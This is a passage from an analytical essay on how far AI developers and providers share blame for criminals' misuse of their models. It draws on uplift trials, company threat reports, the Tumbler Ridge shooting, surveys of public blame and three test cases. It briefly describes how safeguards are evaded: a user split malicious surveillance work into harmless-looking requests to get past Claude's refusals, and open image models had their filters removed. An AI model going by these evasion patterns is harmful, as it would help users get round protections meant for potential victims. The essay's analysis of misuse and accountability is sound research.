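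Epoch's cybersecurity index shows how small gains between models add up. The best closed model scored 157 in March 2026. Two models scored 162 and 165 in April, and by October the best scored 171. No step was larger than six points, but the total rise was fourteen points in about seven months. Nobody knows how many crimes a point corresponds to, so these scores don't measure how much the gains added to misuse.

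The obvious remedy is to report two comparisons, one with the best model already available and one with what was available at a fixed date in the past. The first is fairer to an individual developer, which is hardly responsible for what its rivals did before it. The public needs the second to know how much protection it has lost. The second is also more relevant to what developers ought to do together, as in Young's account of shared responsibility.

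An internet without AI gets harder to use as a baseline every year. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines to keep AI away from their internet group, and four of its 76 members still admitted to using AI tools occasionally. The other group could choose among three companies' models, so the trial measured their combined effect. It doesn't show how much any one company's model contributed, because a participant who lost access to OpenAI's could have switched to Google's.

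### Determined groups and scale

Researchers can't run these experiments on terrorists, so they study students and other volunteers and hope that the results carry over. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concedes that a representative sample is probably impossible, and argues that gains to groups and institutions matter as well as those to individuals. The participants in Cambridge could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they stopped after eight weeks. A determined group could keep going for years and recruit a trained biologist who would recognise the wrong advice that misled the beginners.

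It is hard to say whether such a group would gain more or less from a model, because experts get better answers but also need them less. The trial was easier in some ways than a real crime would be, since the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and participants didn't have to obtain their own materials. As Hong and colleagues warn, the result therefore can't be used to estimate the worst case.

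Trials also tend to measure how often people succeed, but a model's main effect may be on how often they try. A swindler who used to write one letter an hour can have a chatbot write hundreds. If each letter is no more persuasive than before, a study that compares letters will find no uplift, even though the number of victims rises sharply. Hacking attempts are already cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of a popular web browser for roughly $1,000 each.

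Cheap and easy help may also lead people to attempt crimes they would otherwise not have tried. If the model in the invented example led another 20 criminals to try, each with the same 12% chance of success, it would add about four crimes instead of two. A trial cannot measure this effect, because the researchers choose the participants and ask all of them to try.

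## What misuse records show about what providers could see and stop

Unlike researchers who run uplift trials, companies that host models have records of real attempts at misuse, and some publish a selection. The published records show little about how much a model added to a crime, but they often show what the provider noticed, how long it took to notice and what it did next.

### Threat reports and their gaps

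A threat report is a company's own account of people it has caught misusing its models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that writes its reports, leads come from detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then try to work out what the users were doing and who they are, and the company bans their accounts.

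Companies decide which misuse cases to publish, and they can only publish those they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The company warns that these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it found. A company would naturally rather report catching a foreign spy than missing a swindler who robbed pensioners for a year. The fraudster in Case A, whose requests look just like a bank employee's, would probably never appear in a threat report.

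The number of banned accounts doesn't measure how much misuse occurs. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but one group may hold many accounts, and with twice as many investigators Anthropic might have banned more accounts without there being any more crime. The reports are better evidence of what a provider can see, because each case Anthropic caught shows that it could detect that activity at least once.

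Each company also sees only part of what a wrongdoer does, and that part may look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who combine a chatbot with websites, social media accounts and sometimes other companies' models.

### Break-ins, scams and false newspapers

Some of the worst break-ins in Anthropic's report were by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment-card records. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted the authorities and the victims, but it doesn't say how it first detected the group. In another break-in, the thieves went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a ban the next day would have been too late to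 prevent it.

The same criminals stole API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to a model provider. They used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the provider saw requests that seemed to come from the key's legitimate owner. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. By Anthropic's count, this person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and set up a service where anyone could look up a movement's associates by name. The provider could have detected the intruder only from the requests themselves, because the keys' owners were who they claimed to be and stricter identity checks would not have helped.

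Propaganda is easier to catch early because propagandists have to write it before anyone can read it. Anthropic traced about seventy false news websites to a French advertising agency that seems to have sold political influence to any paying client. Shared hosting helped investigators connect the sites to a single account. By then the agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages, though few real people seem to have read them. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, which is accurate in terms of readership but less clearly so given the number of articles already published.

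Anthropic learned of a pro-Russian operation in the Central African Republic from outside investigators, when the operation's material was already airing daily on an FM radio station. Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused one of the user's worst requests, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. But the refusal apparently did not lead anyone to the account, since Anthropic says it first identified the network through the investigators' tip. A provider can therefore have a warning in its records that no employee knows about.

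OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer mistakes. An honest exporter wants the same help, so a provider can infer very little about a user's intent from a request for better English. The report also describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after OpenAI had banned it.

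The provider of a hosted model can stop helping a user, but it can't take back a program, letter or picture the model has already produced. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. He had the warrant requirement removed from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. The code left Anthropic's control section by section while his account was still open. Anthropic banned him, but the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a local model, and Anthropic concedes that the ban did not stop the agency from using it.

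### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) puts the number of injured at about 25. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged conversations in which she described scenarios involving gun violence.

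The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the conversations and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it because it judged that her activity did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". She evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had published her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

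Lepora and Goodin would ask what OpenAI could have expected in June 2025, before the massacre. That depends on what the shooter had written and on how many other people write such things and never hurt anyone, and outsiders know neither. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the provincial attorney general's complaint that the company would not hand over the conversations. OpenAI has also gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It may have sound legal reasons. But until somebody independent reads the conversations, we can't tell whether the employees who wanted to call the police had seen something their managers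 missed, or would have wanted to report hundreds of harmless people too.

The conversations might also settle whether ChatGPT helped her prepare. If it did, OpenAI contributed to the attack, however unwillingly. If she only described violence to it, OpenAI was more like a neighbour who overhears a threat through the wall. Banning her would then have been no great help to anyone, because there was little contribution to withdraw, and it would also have closed OpenAI's view of a person some of its staff thought dangerous. The neighbour can still deserve blame for keeping quiet, but for failing to prevent a wrong and not for assisting it. (The legal duty to warn is narrower than the moral one, as OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University suit assumes.)

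According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026), OpenAI said within weeks that changes to its rules would have sent this case to the police. By April, the company said in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its criteria accounted for dangerous users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date. That seems an improvement, but it is much harder to write a rule that avoids flagging many novelists and unhappy teenagers than one that would have caught a single known killer.

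The number of referrals has risen. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of another *Wall Street Journal* report, puts the usual number at 15 to 30 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 in three months, over six times as many as in a busy year previously. Rijo complains that OpenAI gave no baseline, and the older figure is only a rough one. We would also need to know how many of the people referred the police found to be dangerous, and how many dangerous people the company missed.

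### Altered models and Grok

Unlike OpenAI, which had seen the account it banned, a developer that has published a model's weights has no user accounts to monitor. In 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, took GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. He then ran it on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) discusses the case because of the response from Hugging Face, the website where Kilcher had offered his version for download. Its chief executive stepped in three days after the model appeared, and the staff eventually blocked access to it.

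EleutherAI had no further role after publishing GPT-J. The website's operators could see the altered model, read its description and count its downloads, so they had to decide what to do about it. They had no policy for such a case and had to work one out in public. Gorwa and Veale found a similar problem at Civitai, a marketplace for image models, where users offered tools that others used to make sexual images of people without their consent. This is almost exactly Case B, in which the original model's developer can no longer intervene but an intermediary business can still see and remove what it hosts.

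The developer of an open model can't count the pictures people make with it. Researchers have to look for them wherever people post them, and they won't find a picture sent privately to a victim's colleagues. A company that hosts its model can count the misuse it detects. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. An open model's developer would have had nothing to report however badly people were using the model, so this count doesn't show that OpenAI's service is more dangerous than an open model.

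xAI could not plead blindness of this sort when people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images in early 2026, because it was running Grok itself. Fortune (2026) reports that European regulators opened investigations into Grok over sexualised material, including deepfake nudes. An investigation is not a finding, and the regulators may yet decide that xAI did what the law required. But the difference in what the two developers could do doesn't depend on the outcome. A company in xAI's position can refuse the request, check the picture before the user receives it, and change the system for everyone at once. A host that learns of such pictures and leaves the feature as it is makes a new decision every day.

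Which model produced the picture makes no difference to the person in it. The developer in Case B did something that no one could reverse, so xAI is not necessarily more to blame. That depends on how much each could have foreseen.

### From some criminals to this criminal

Every large provider, like every bank, knows that some of its users are criminals. This general knowledge is a reason to take ordinary precautions, such as training a model to refuse requests that openly seek help with a crime. It is seldom a reason to shut down the service, because a provider that knows only this much can't exclude the criminals without excluding everybody.

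A provider may also know how people misuse its model without knowing who will do it next. Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards* summarises a 2025 campaign in which an extortionist used Claude against 17 organisations in one month, with demands above $500,000. After that, Anthropic could not treat the ShinyHunters affiliates as a complete surprise. It also learned how people get round its safeguards. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building tools to spy on people inside Iran, but the safeguards did less well when he broke the work into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web design.

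A provider that knows of such a pattern should change its product. It could, for example, have software examine a user's requests together, though this will sometimes stop an innocent web designer. Anthropic says it uses its findings in its safeguards, but for most of its cases outsiders cannot check how well this works. Because Anthropic has published the pattern, a competitor whose model can be tricked in the same way next year can hardly say that nobody could have known.

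Knowledge of a particular customer changes the provider's position most. In Case C, the provider can investigate one account and close it if necessary, without any loss to other customers. Specific knowledge probably increases blame mainly because it lets the provider refuse one customer without harming others, not because the provider is any more wicked. The drug company in Direct Sales could have stopped selling morphine to one doctor without depriving any hospital of it.

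Specific knowledge comes in degrees, though. An alert from monitoring software is not enough for the provider to know of misuse, because the customer in Case C might be a security firm hired to attack its clients' systems. The provider should ask before it closes the account. If the answer is poor and the alerts continue, the provider knows about as much as it ever will. A provider that never opens its alerts is not as innocent as one that received none.

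Ignoring a pattern of misuse can be worse than ignoring one customer's misuse. The customer may deface a few websites, while the pattern may involve thousands of people losing their savings. A provider has a weaker excuse for not acting when it knows about a specific case, but the greater the harm, the better the excuse it needs. If the harm were widespread enough, even general awareness of it could make releasing the model wrong.

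### The objection from privacy

Watching users closely would intrude on their privacy, though these records seem to favour it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's lawyers reportedly argued for users' privacy when employees wanted to report more people to the police.

The arithmetic supports the lawyers' position surprisingly well. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them will attack somebody this year. A very good screening system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others. If the provider passed on every name, the police would receive about 1,009, and 1,000 of these people would never have hurt anyone. A visit from armed officers could endanger some of them. Others who are frightened by their own thoughts might stop telling anyone about them, and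 a few could become more dangerous because of it.

These figures are invented, and human reviewers would remove many of the mistakes. But to do this, the reviewers have to read users' private conversations. OpenAI says their access is limited and confidential, but users have to trust OpenAI to be reassured by that.

Governments can request any data that a provider stores. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026. In many of these cases the police were presumably looking for real criminals, but the Malian dossier system suggests that not every government limits itself to that. If a company keeps everyone's conversations to detect fraud, secret police can also request them.

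The objection is strong against sending names to the police and fairly strong against having employees read conversations. It has much less force against refusing to help, because the model has to process a request to answer it, so refusing exposes no more of the user's information than answering would. Some of OpenAI's latest measures work this way. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons, and Rijo notes that this applies even when they show no violent intent. That is unfair to teenagers who need the information for something like a history essay, but it doesn't require anyone to read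 their messages.

So a provider can't use privacy to excuse a model that writes the fraudulent letter on request. Privacy is a better excuse for not discovering the fraudster in Case A, whom the provider could have found only by examining the affairs of many bank clerks.

### Chosen ignorance

If specific knowledge makes a provider more to blame, a cynical company might avoid gaining it. It could delete its records every night, or publish the weights and leave it to others to track who uses them. Ramakrishnan worries that a company may leave models untested to avoid creating evidence a jury could later see, and the same worry applies to evidence about users.

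Suppose the morphine company's sales manager had told his clerks to stop adding up each doctor's orders because the totals were becoming embarrassing. He would then not have known about the 400 doses a day, but it seems absurd that this should make him less to blame. He knew enough to guess what the totals would show, and he avoided them so he could go on selling. Perhaps he is still slightly better than a manager who reads the totals and sells anyway, since he has left himself some room for doubt, but he created that doubt himself and profited from it.

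Ignorance can also be a side effect of something worthwhile. A developer may publish its weights so that hospitals can keep patients' records on their own computers, knowing that it will also be unable to see criminals' use of the model. That loss is unintended, and the developer would welcome a way to stop criminals without affecting the hospitals. The manualists would have recognised this distinction between intended and foreseen effects, though they would still have asked for a proportionate reason. A practical test of the motive is whether the company would still have given up its view of users if nobody could ever sue or blame it for what it saw. The morphine manager fails this test, because he would have kept his totals if nobody could have held them against him.

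Providers often don't know about a problem because nobody thought to look for it or nobody paid for the search, rather than out of cynicism or as a side effect of something good. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation but not yet for users in distress, and so missed how many disturbing conversations there were. OpenAI seems to have overlooked the problem rather than deliberately avoided it. But a company can't give that explanation after the first cases come to light, because if it still doesn't search, it has decided not to.

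The same is true of staffing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. Reviewers are not to blame for messages they had no time to open. Their employer decided how many reviewers to hire, and if it could have afforded more, the fact that an alert went unread does little to excuse it. In Case C, a provider might object that its monitoring system produces thousands of alerts a day, but it chose to have that many customers.

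A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use their copies, so it has to look for misuse in other ways. Before release, it can pay testers to try retraining the model for abuse, since strangers will certainly try too. Afterwards, it can check the public sites where people share altered versions and ask them to remove the worst ones. This won't identify the users, but it will show how they are misusing the model. Suppose the developer in Case B does this for a year, finds hundreds of versions made to produce fake nude images of colleagues, and then publishes a better image model with the same weak safeguards. It knows quite well how people will misuse the new model, even though it can't name anyone who will.

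## Whom experts, developers and the public hold responsible

Jurors, legislators and customers will judge the developer in Case B whatever philosophers conclude, and researchers have begun to ask people how they would judge. The answers are much better evidence of what people think than of who deserves blame, partly because the researchers often asked about something other than blame.

### A panel of 272 experts

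For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers in between. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everybody's ratings, along with anonymous comments, and could change their own. Because the comments were anonymous, junior researchers had less reason to defer to famous professors. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

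The survey covered 24 risks, including three kinds of deliberate misuse: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud. For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Users received at most a moderate rating, although Saeri and colleagues elsewhere describe users' ratings as moderate to high for many risks.

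The paper also reports that the experts reached consensus that developers are highly responsible for malicious use in particular. Consensus required at least 90% of the ratings to lie within one point of the median, so an expert who rated developers only "moderately responsible" (3) could still be part of a consensus around a median of 4.

The survey doesn't show that these experts blame the developer for a fraud more than they blame the swindler, because its definition of "responsibility" combined three things: how far someone should lead efforts against a risk, how well equipped they are to do so, and how much they cause or contribute to the harm. The first two are about preventing future harm, and a company can have a duty to do that without having done anything wrong. The experts gave one rating for all three, so nobody can tell how much of a 5 reflects causing harm and how much reflects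 being able to stop it.

The survey also had no category for criminals. The research team's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines users as those who "use or rely on AI systems without significant modification". That includes both nurses and swindlers, but seems to exclude the strangers in Case B, who modify the model. One expert who commented on cyberattacks called users "minimally responsible" because they do not control how systems are built or repaired. This expert was presumably thinking of innocent users, since that would be a very odd thing to say about the attackers. The low ratings for users therefore don't show that the experts would be lenient toward criminals.

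The experts' comments are more informative than the medians. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share but the platforms are the best place to intervene. This is a good argument for expecting developers to act against misuse, but not for calling them guilty of it. Another, disagreeing with the majority in a comment on discrimination, argued that if knife makers had to answer for stabbings, they would make blunt knives and determined criminals would use clubs. A third objected to rating governments as responsible for fraud, arguing that a judge's responsibility for crime is very different from that of a criminal or someone who makes lock-picks.

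The panel also included few developers. About 45% of the experts who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies, so most of the panel was assigning work to others. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 84 and 96 people rated each kind of misuse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than others do. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Banks have an interest in who answers for fraud, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

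### Developers on their own part

In October 2024 a research group on language generation, the study of programs that write text, asked its members what harm their work might do. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (Van Miltenburg, 2025) reports that 23 of the 400 to 500 people on the mailing list replied. One called the question "ridiculous", since a person could think of bad uses for matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. Another said that language generation was open to malicious use "like any other technology". Others listed particular harms, including three who mentioned scams or phishing.

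The comparison with a hammer came from one researcher in a small survey, but it deserves an answer because it resembles Andrew Ng's view that liability belongs to applications and not to the models beneath them. The researcher is right that the mere possibility of misuse is a weak criticism. But a hammer cannot be designed to refuse certain tasks, and respondents to the same survey suggested building models that do. Another respondent wrote that nobody has to use AI who doesn't want to. Van Miltenburg replies that people who don't use AI can still be affected by other people's use of it, as the pensioners in Case A were.

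*AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) describes a study in which Widder and Dawn Nafus asked 27 people who worked on AI, from data labellers to builders of finished products, which ethical problems they thought they had the ability and the responsibility to address. Programmers usually build large systems from modules, standard parts they can use without knowing how they work inside. Someone can therefore collect training pictures without knowing what the model will do, or build an app without knowing where the pictures came from. Widder concludes that this scatters the knowledge people would need to foresee misuse, which makes it easy for each of them to disown responsibility for the whole system.

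Widder had also helped to interview the deepfake programmers who relied on the replaceability argument. "I couldn't have known" is a better excuse than "someone else would have done it", provided it is true. Lepora and Goodin count what a helper could and should have known as knowledge, and that depends a great deal on the helper's job. Someone who labels pictures for a subcontractor can hardly find out what the finished product will do, but the company that puts the parts together can ask. That company probably also studies its customers closely to sell to them, so it should be able to learn what they mean to do with the product as well as what they want to buy.

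These interviews are now dated. Large providers have since published reports on how criminals use their models, so their engineers could hardly say today that they had no way of knowing about misuse, though a volunteer who maintains one small component still might.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) reviews existing studies of developers and adds no new survey. It discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone to account for something many people contributed to. It finds that developers think they are responsible for more than their job requires, but they lack a professional community that would examine their choices, and many of their workplaces make it hard to act on their conscience. This picture is more sympathetic than the excuses alone suggest, and it puts some of the fault on employers. But we should be a little careful with what developers tell interviewers, because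 they have reason to play down the harm their tools do and to sound conscientious to an ethics researcher.

### What the public says

No good poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how the public divides blame for deliberate misuse between users and developers, though several polls have covered related questions.

YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible when AI systems got into other organisations' computers without permission during internal testing. More than half (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, and 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. Most (64%) wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes. But nobody had told those systems to break in, so respondents could not weigh the company's responsibility against that of a person misusing the system.

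Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults to rank four answers to the question of who bears the most responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% gave first place to the platform that carried the content. The title overstates this result, since another 32% ranked the platform second, and a person can rank it third and still think it very responsible. These figures also concern the platforms that carry the content rather than the developers of the models that generate it.

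ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, in which 67% said that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government disagrees. The poll was about military and government use, and some people who want companies to be able to refuse the military might not want them to vet ordinary customers.

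In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants, recruited online, read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In one version, which 81 people read, the user orders the hack. The developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of its competitors. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. The user averaged 87.5, the developer about 78 and the AI system about 49.

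These participants blamed the developer despite the user's guilt, and they did not blame the user less because the developer had been reckless. In an earlier experiment, other participants read about the same order in a story without a developer and gave the user a blame score of about 87. So people don't seem to divide a fixed amount of blame for deliberate misuse, at least when their scores don't have to add up to 100. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly found in an earlier experiment that British participants blamed people more for harmful output if they had used a language model than if they had worked without one.

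Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research by Joo, who found that people who see an AI as human-like blame it more and blame the humans involved less. But when participants rated each party independently, they did not blame the company less. A poll that makes people pick one culprit may therefore understate how much they blame the developer.

Carro and Lagnado's participants also thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the hack. On average, they rated the likelihood of the hack without the developer's contribution at about 29 out of 100. Someone who accepted the replaceability argument would have given a higher rating, because a determined thief might have used another company's model.

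The developer in the story behaved badly, so the score of 78 is more relevant to Case C, where the provider ignores its own alerts. It can't be applied to Case A, where the developer may have taken every reasonable precaution. Carro and Lagnado also tried a version where the developer had skipped the security tests, and participants judged the developer about as harshly. This might suggest that companies can't reduce their blame by not testing. But the user in that version had asked only for money, and the AI chose to steal it, so the two versions differed in more than the developer's conduct. Repeating the experiment with a malicious user and a careful developer would be very useful.

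### Hindsight and bad outcomes

Everybody in this experiment knew that the accounts had been hacked, and that knowledge can inflate blame. People who know that something happened tend to think it was easier to predict than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In the invented screening example, software flagged 1,009 people, nine of whom would go on to attack somebody. Before any attack, a reviewer who opened one of those conversations should have put the chance of an attack at less than 1%. After an attack, the public reads only the attacker's conversation, and every violent line in it looks like a warning. If independent readers review the Tumbler Ridge conversations, the fairest test would be to mix them with other flagged conversations and see whether the readers can pick them out.

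The severity of the outcome can also distort judgement. Suppose two developers skip the same safety test. A thief uses the first developer's model to cheat a man out of £40, and another uses the second's to empty a hospital's accounts, forcing it to cancel operations. If neither developer had more reason than the other to expect serious harm, they were equally careless. Most people would still be much angrier with the second. The second developer may well owe more compensation because the loss is larger, but the extra anger is a response to bad luck.

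The severity of a harm affects how much a developer is to blame if the developer could have expected that severity. A company whose model might help somebody make a pathogen ought to take more care than one whose model can only write letters, and it is more to blame for carelessness even if nobody ever makes the pathogen. It is a mistake to judge fault by the damage that results. Doing so can also make a developer that was lucky look less at fault than it was. One example is a developer that shared the forecasters' expectations before the laboratory trial in Massachusetts and released an unprotected model anyway.

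Experimenters can measure these effects by giving some participants the same story with a harmless ending or no ending. Carro and Lagnado didn't do this, so we can't tell how much of the developer's score of 78 depends on the theft. Hindsight was less of a problem for the Delphi panel, which rated risks over the following five years. But the experts also estimated the chance of catastrophes that might kill more than a million people, and thinking about those may have raised their ratings of everyone who could help prevent them.

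### What agreement is evidence for

Suppose a perfect poll found that 90% of the public blamed the developer in Case A. If most of them wrongly believed that the provider could see who was a real bank employee, the poll would measure only how common that mistake was. A larger sample would not correct a mistake that people share. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts' disagreements about responsibility were largely about values and that more data would not resolve them. Much of what the experts agreed on presumably also depends on values that more data would not settle.

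People's moral judgements still have some value, and the argument about Jim and the jellybeans relied on one. But a reader of that story knows every relevant fact and can ask which of them led to their verdict. Most polls count verdicts without recording the reasons, whereas the expert who wrote about blunt knives gave reasons that others can dispute.

Surveys are much better evidence of how people will react. Jurors come from the same public, and Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Jurors may therefore blame a company that ignored its own test results, even if a criminal instructed the model. Legislators read polls too, and the large majority YouGov found in favour of legal liability may well encourage them to act. The test in the European directive is how safe people are *entitled* to expect a product to be, not how safe they do expect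 it to be, but a judge may find it hard to separate the two.

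## Applying the distinctions to release and access decisions

Six questions recur in the theology, philosophy and case law on helping a wrongdoer: what the helper intended, how close the help was to the wrong, whether the wrongdoer needed it, what the helper knew, whether she could withdraw the help, and whether she had a proportionate reason for giving it. The table gives brief answers for the three test cases, based on what each company could have expected when it acted.

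| Question | Case A: letters from a hosted chatbot | Case B: an open-weight image model | Case C: a flagged API account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | None | None | Probably none, though it wants the customer's money |
| Proximity | Close: the chatbot writes the words that deceive | Distant: some people retrain the model and others make the pictures | Close: the customer seems to use the model in the break-ins |
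| Necessity | Low: many tools can write a polite letter | High for the first capable open model, lower once others exist | Uncertain: the customer might go elsewhere |
| Knowledge | Only that some users are swindlers | That strangers would probably remove the refusals | That this account looks like a hacker's |
| Reversibility | Could close the account, but sees no reason to | None after publication | Could suspend the account today |
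| Proportionate reason | Strong: honest clerks need letters | Strong for publishing an image model, weaker for publishing this one | Almost none |
| Verdict | Not to blame if it took ordinary precautions | To blame if it had a safer option | To blame |

### The three verdicts

In Case A the provider is very close to the fraud but probably isn't to blame. Closeness usually counts against a helper because a close helper can see the wrong, but this provider saw what looked like a bank clerk at work. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, discuss the similar problem of spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person while posing as someone that person trusts. These messages are hard to tell from marketing emails, so a provider that tried to block them all would obstruct a lot of honest business. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers flag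 users who repeatedly produce suspicious text, then investigate them or limit their use.

A provider that did no monitoring would be careless, but it would not be responsible for these pensioners' losses, because monitoring would not have caught this man.

Case B is harder. The developer trained its model to refuse, and it had an honest reason for publishing, since illustrators and researchers would use the model too. But it could have known how weak such safeguards are. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. They also describe a better precaution, which is to filter the training data. OpenAI filtered sexual and violent pictures out of the data for its image model DALL-E 2, and Stable Diffusion's developers later did something similar.

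So the developer needs a reason for publishing this model rather than a version trained without sexual images. The general need for image models doesn't justify that choice, because the safer version would have served nearly everyone who needs one. It would have been less useful to artists who paint nudes, and a stranger could still have retrained it to make sexual images, though with more work. If the safer version would have spared an appreciable number of victims, the developer is to blame for the harm to them. It is less to blame if equally capable models were already public, since one more would probably have created few new victims.

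In Case C the only real doubt is about intention. The provider would presumably be just as happy to take the same fees from a lawful business, so it doesn't need the hacking to succeed. Its cooperation is material, to use Liguori's term, but that does little to excuse it without a proportionate reason, and one customer's fees are not a proportionate reason for helping someone break into other people's computers. Under Slater's rule, the chance that the customer would move to another company could only strengthen an excuse the provider already had, and it has none.

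If the customer turns out to be a security firm acting with its clients' permission, nobody has been wronged, but the provider was still at fault for not asking.

### When distance and control conflict

A developer that publishes a model's weights is further from each misuse than one that hosts the model, but it gives up the host's power to stop misuse. The developer in Case B therefore looks less blameworthy than the provider in Case A on proximity and more blameworthy on reversibility, and a committee has to decide which matters more.

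Whether a release can be reversed should usually count for more than the developer's distance from the misuse. Distance excuses a helper mainly because it makes the wrong less certain, but when a million people download a model, some misuse is almost certain. If distance still excused the developer, a company could reduce its blame by publishing its weights or selling through a reseller, without making anyone safer.

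A provider's ability to stop misuse counts in its favour only if the provider uses it. A company that hosts its model but never reads its misuse alerts knows no more about misuse than a developer that published its weights, and its users lack the independence that open weights would have given them. The developer that published its weights may well deserve less blame than the host.

### Which questions a committee can answer beforehand

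A committee can easily answer whether a developer intends its model to be misused, but the answer almost never helps in choosing between release options. It is a reason to condemn a product built for abuse, such as DeepNude, an application that used AI to remove people's clothing from pictures. But no mainstream developer sets out to help swindlers, so the answer is the same whether it hosts a model or publishes it. A dishonest company can also easily hide its intentions by keeping incriminating remarks out of its minutes.

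Assessing proximity takes little more than a diagram of the supply chain. Proximity distinguishes between release and access options, but it favours whichever one puts more people between the developer and the harm, so a company can appear less to blame just by adding a middleman.

A committee can partly measure necessity by testing whether its model is ahead of those already public. However, the result goes out of date within months, and a company can choose a baseline that makes it look better.

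Before a release, the committee can ask what kinds of misuse to expect and which form of release would let it learn more, even though nobody yet knows which users will be criminals. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, add that a developer thinking of publishing a model should assess what other people could turn it into by fine-tuning it. The most obvious way for a developer to evade blame that depends on knowledge is to avoid investigating these risks.

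Whether a release can be reversed is the easiest question to answer and the hardest to answer falsely, because it depends on whether the company could switch the model off next week. It also distinguishes hosting a model from publishing it more sharply than any other question. The main risk is that a committee will count powers the company doesn't have the staff to use.

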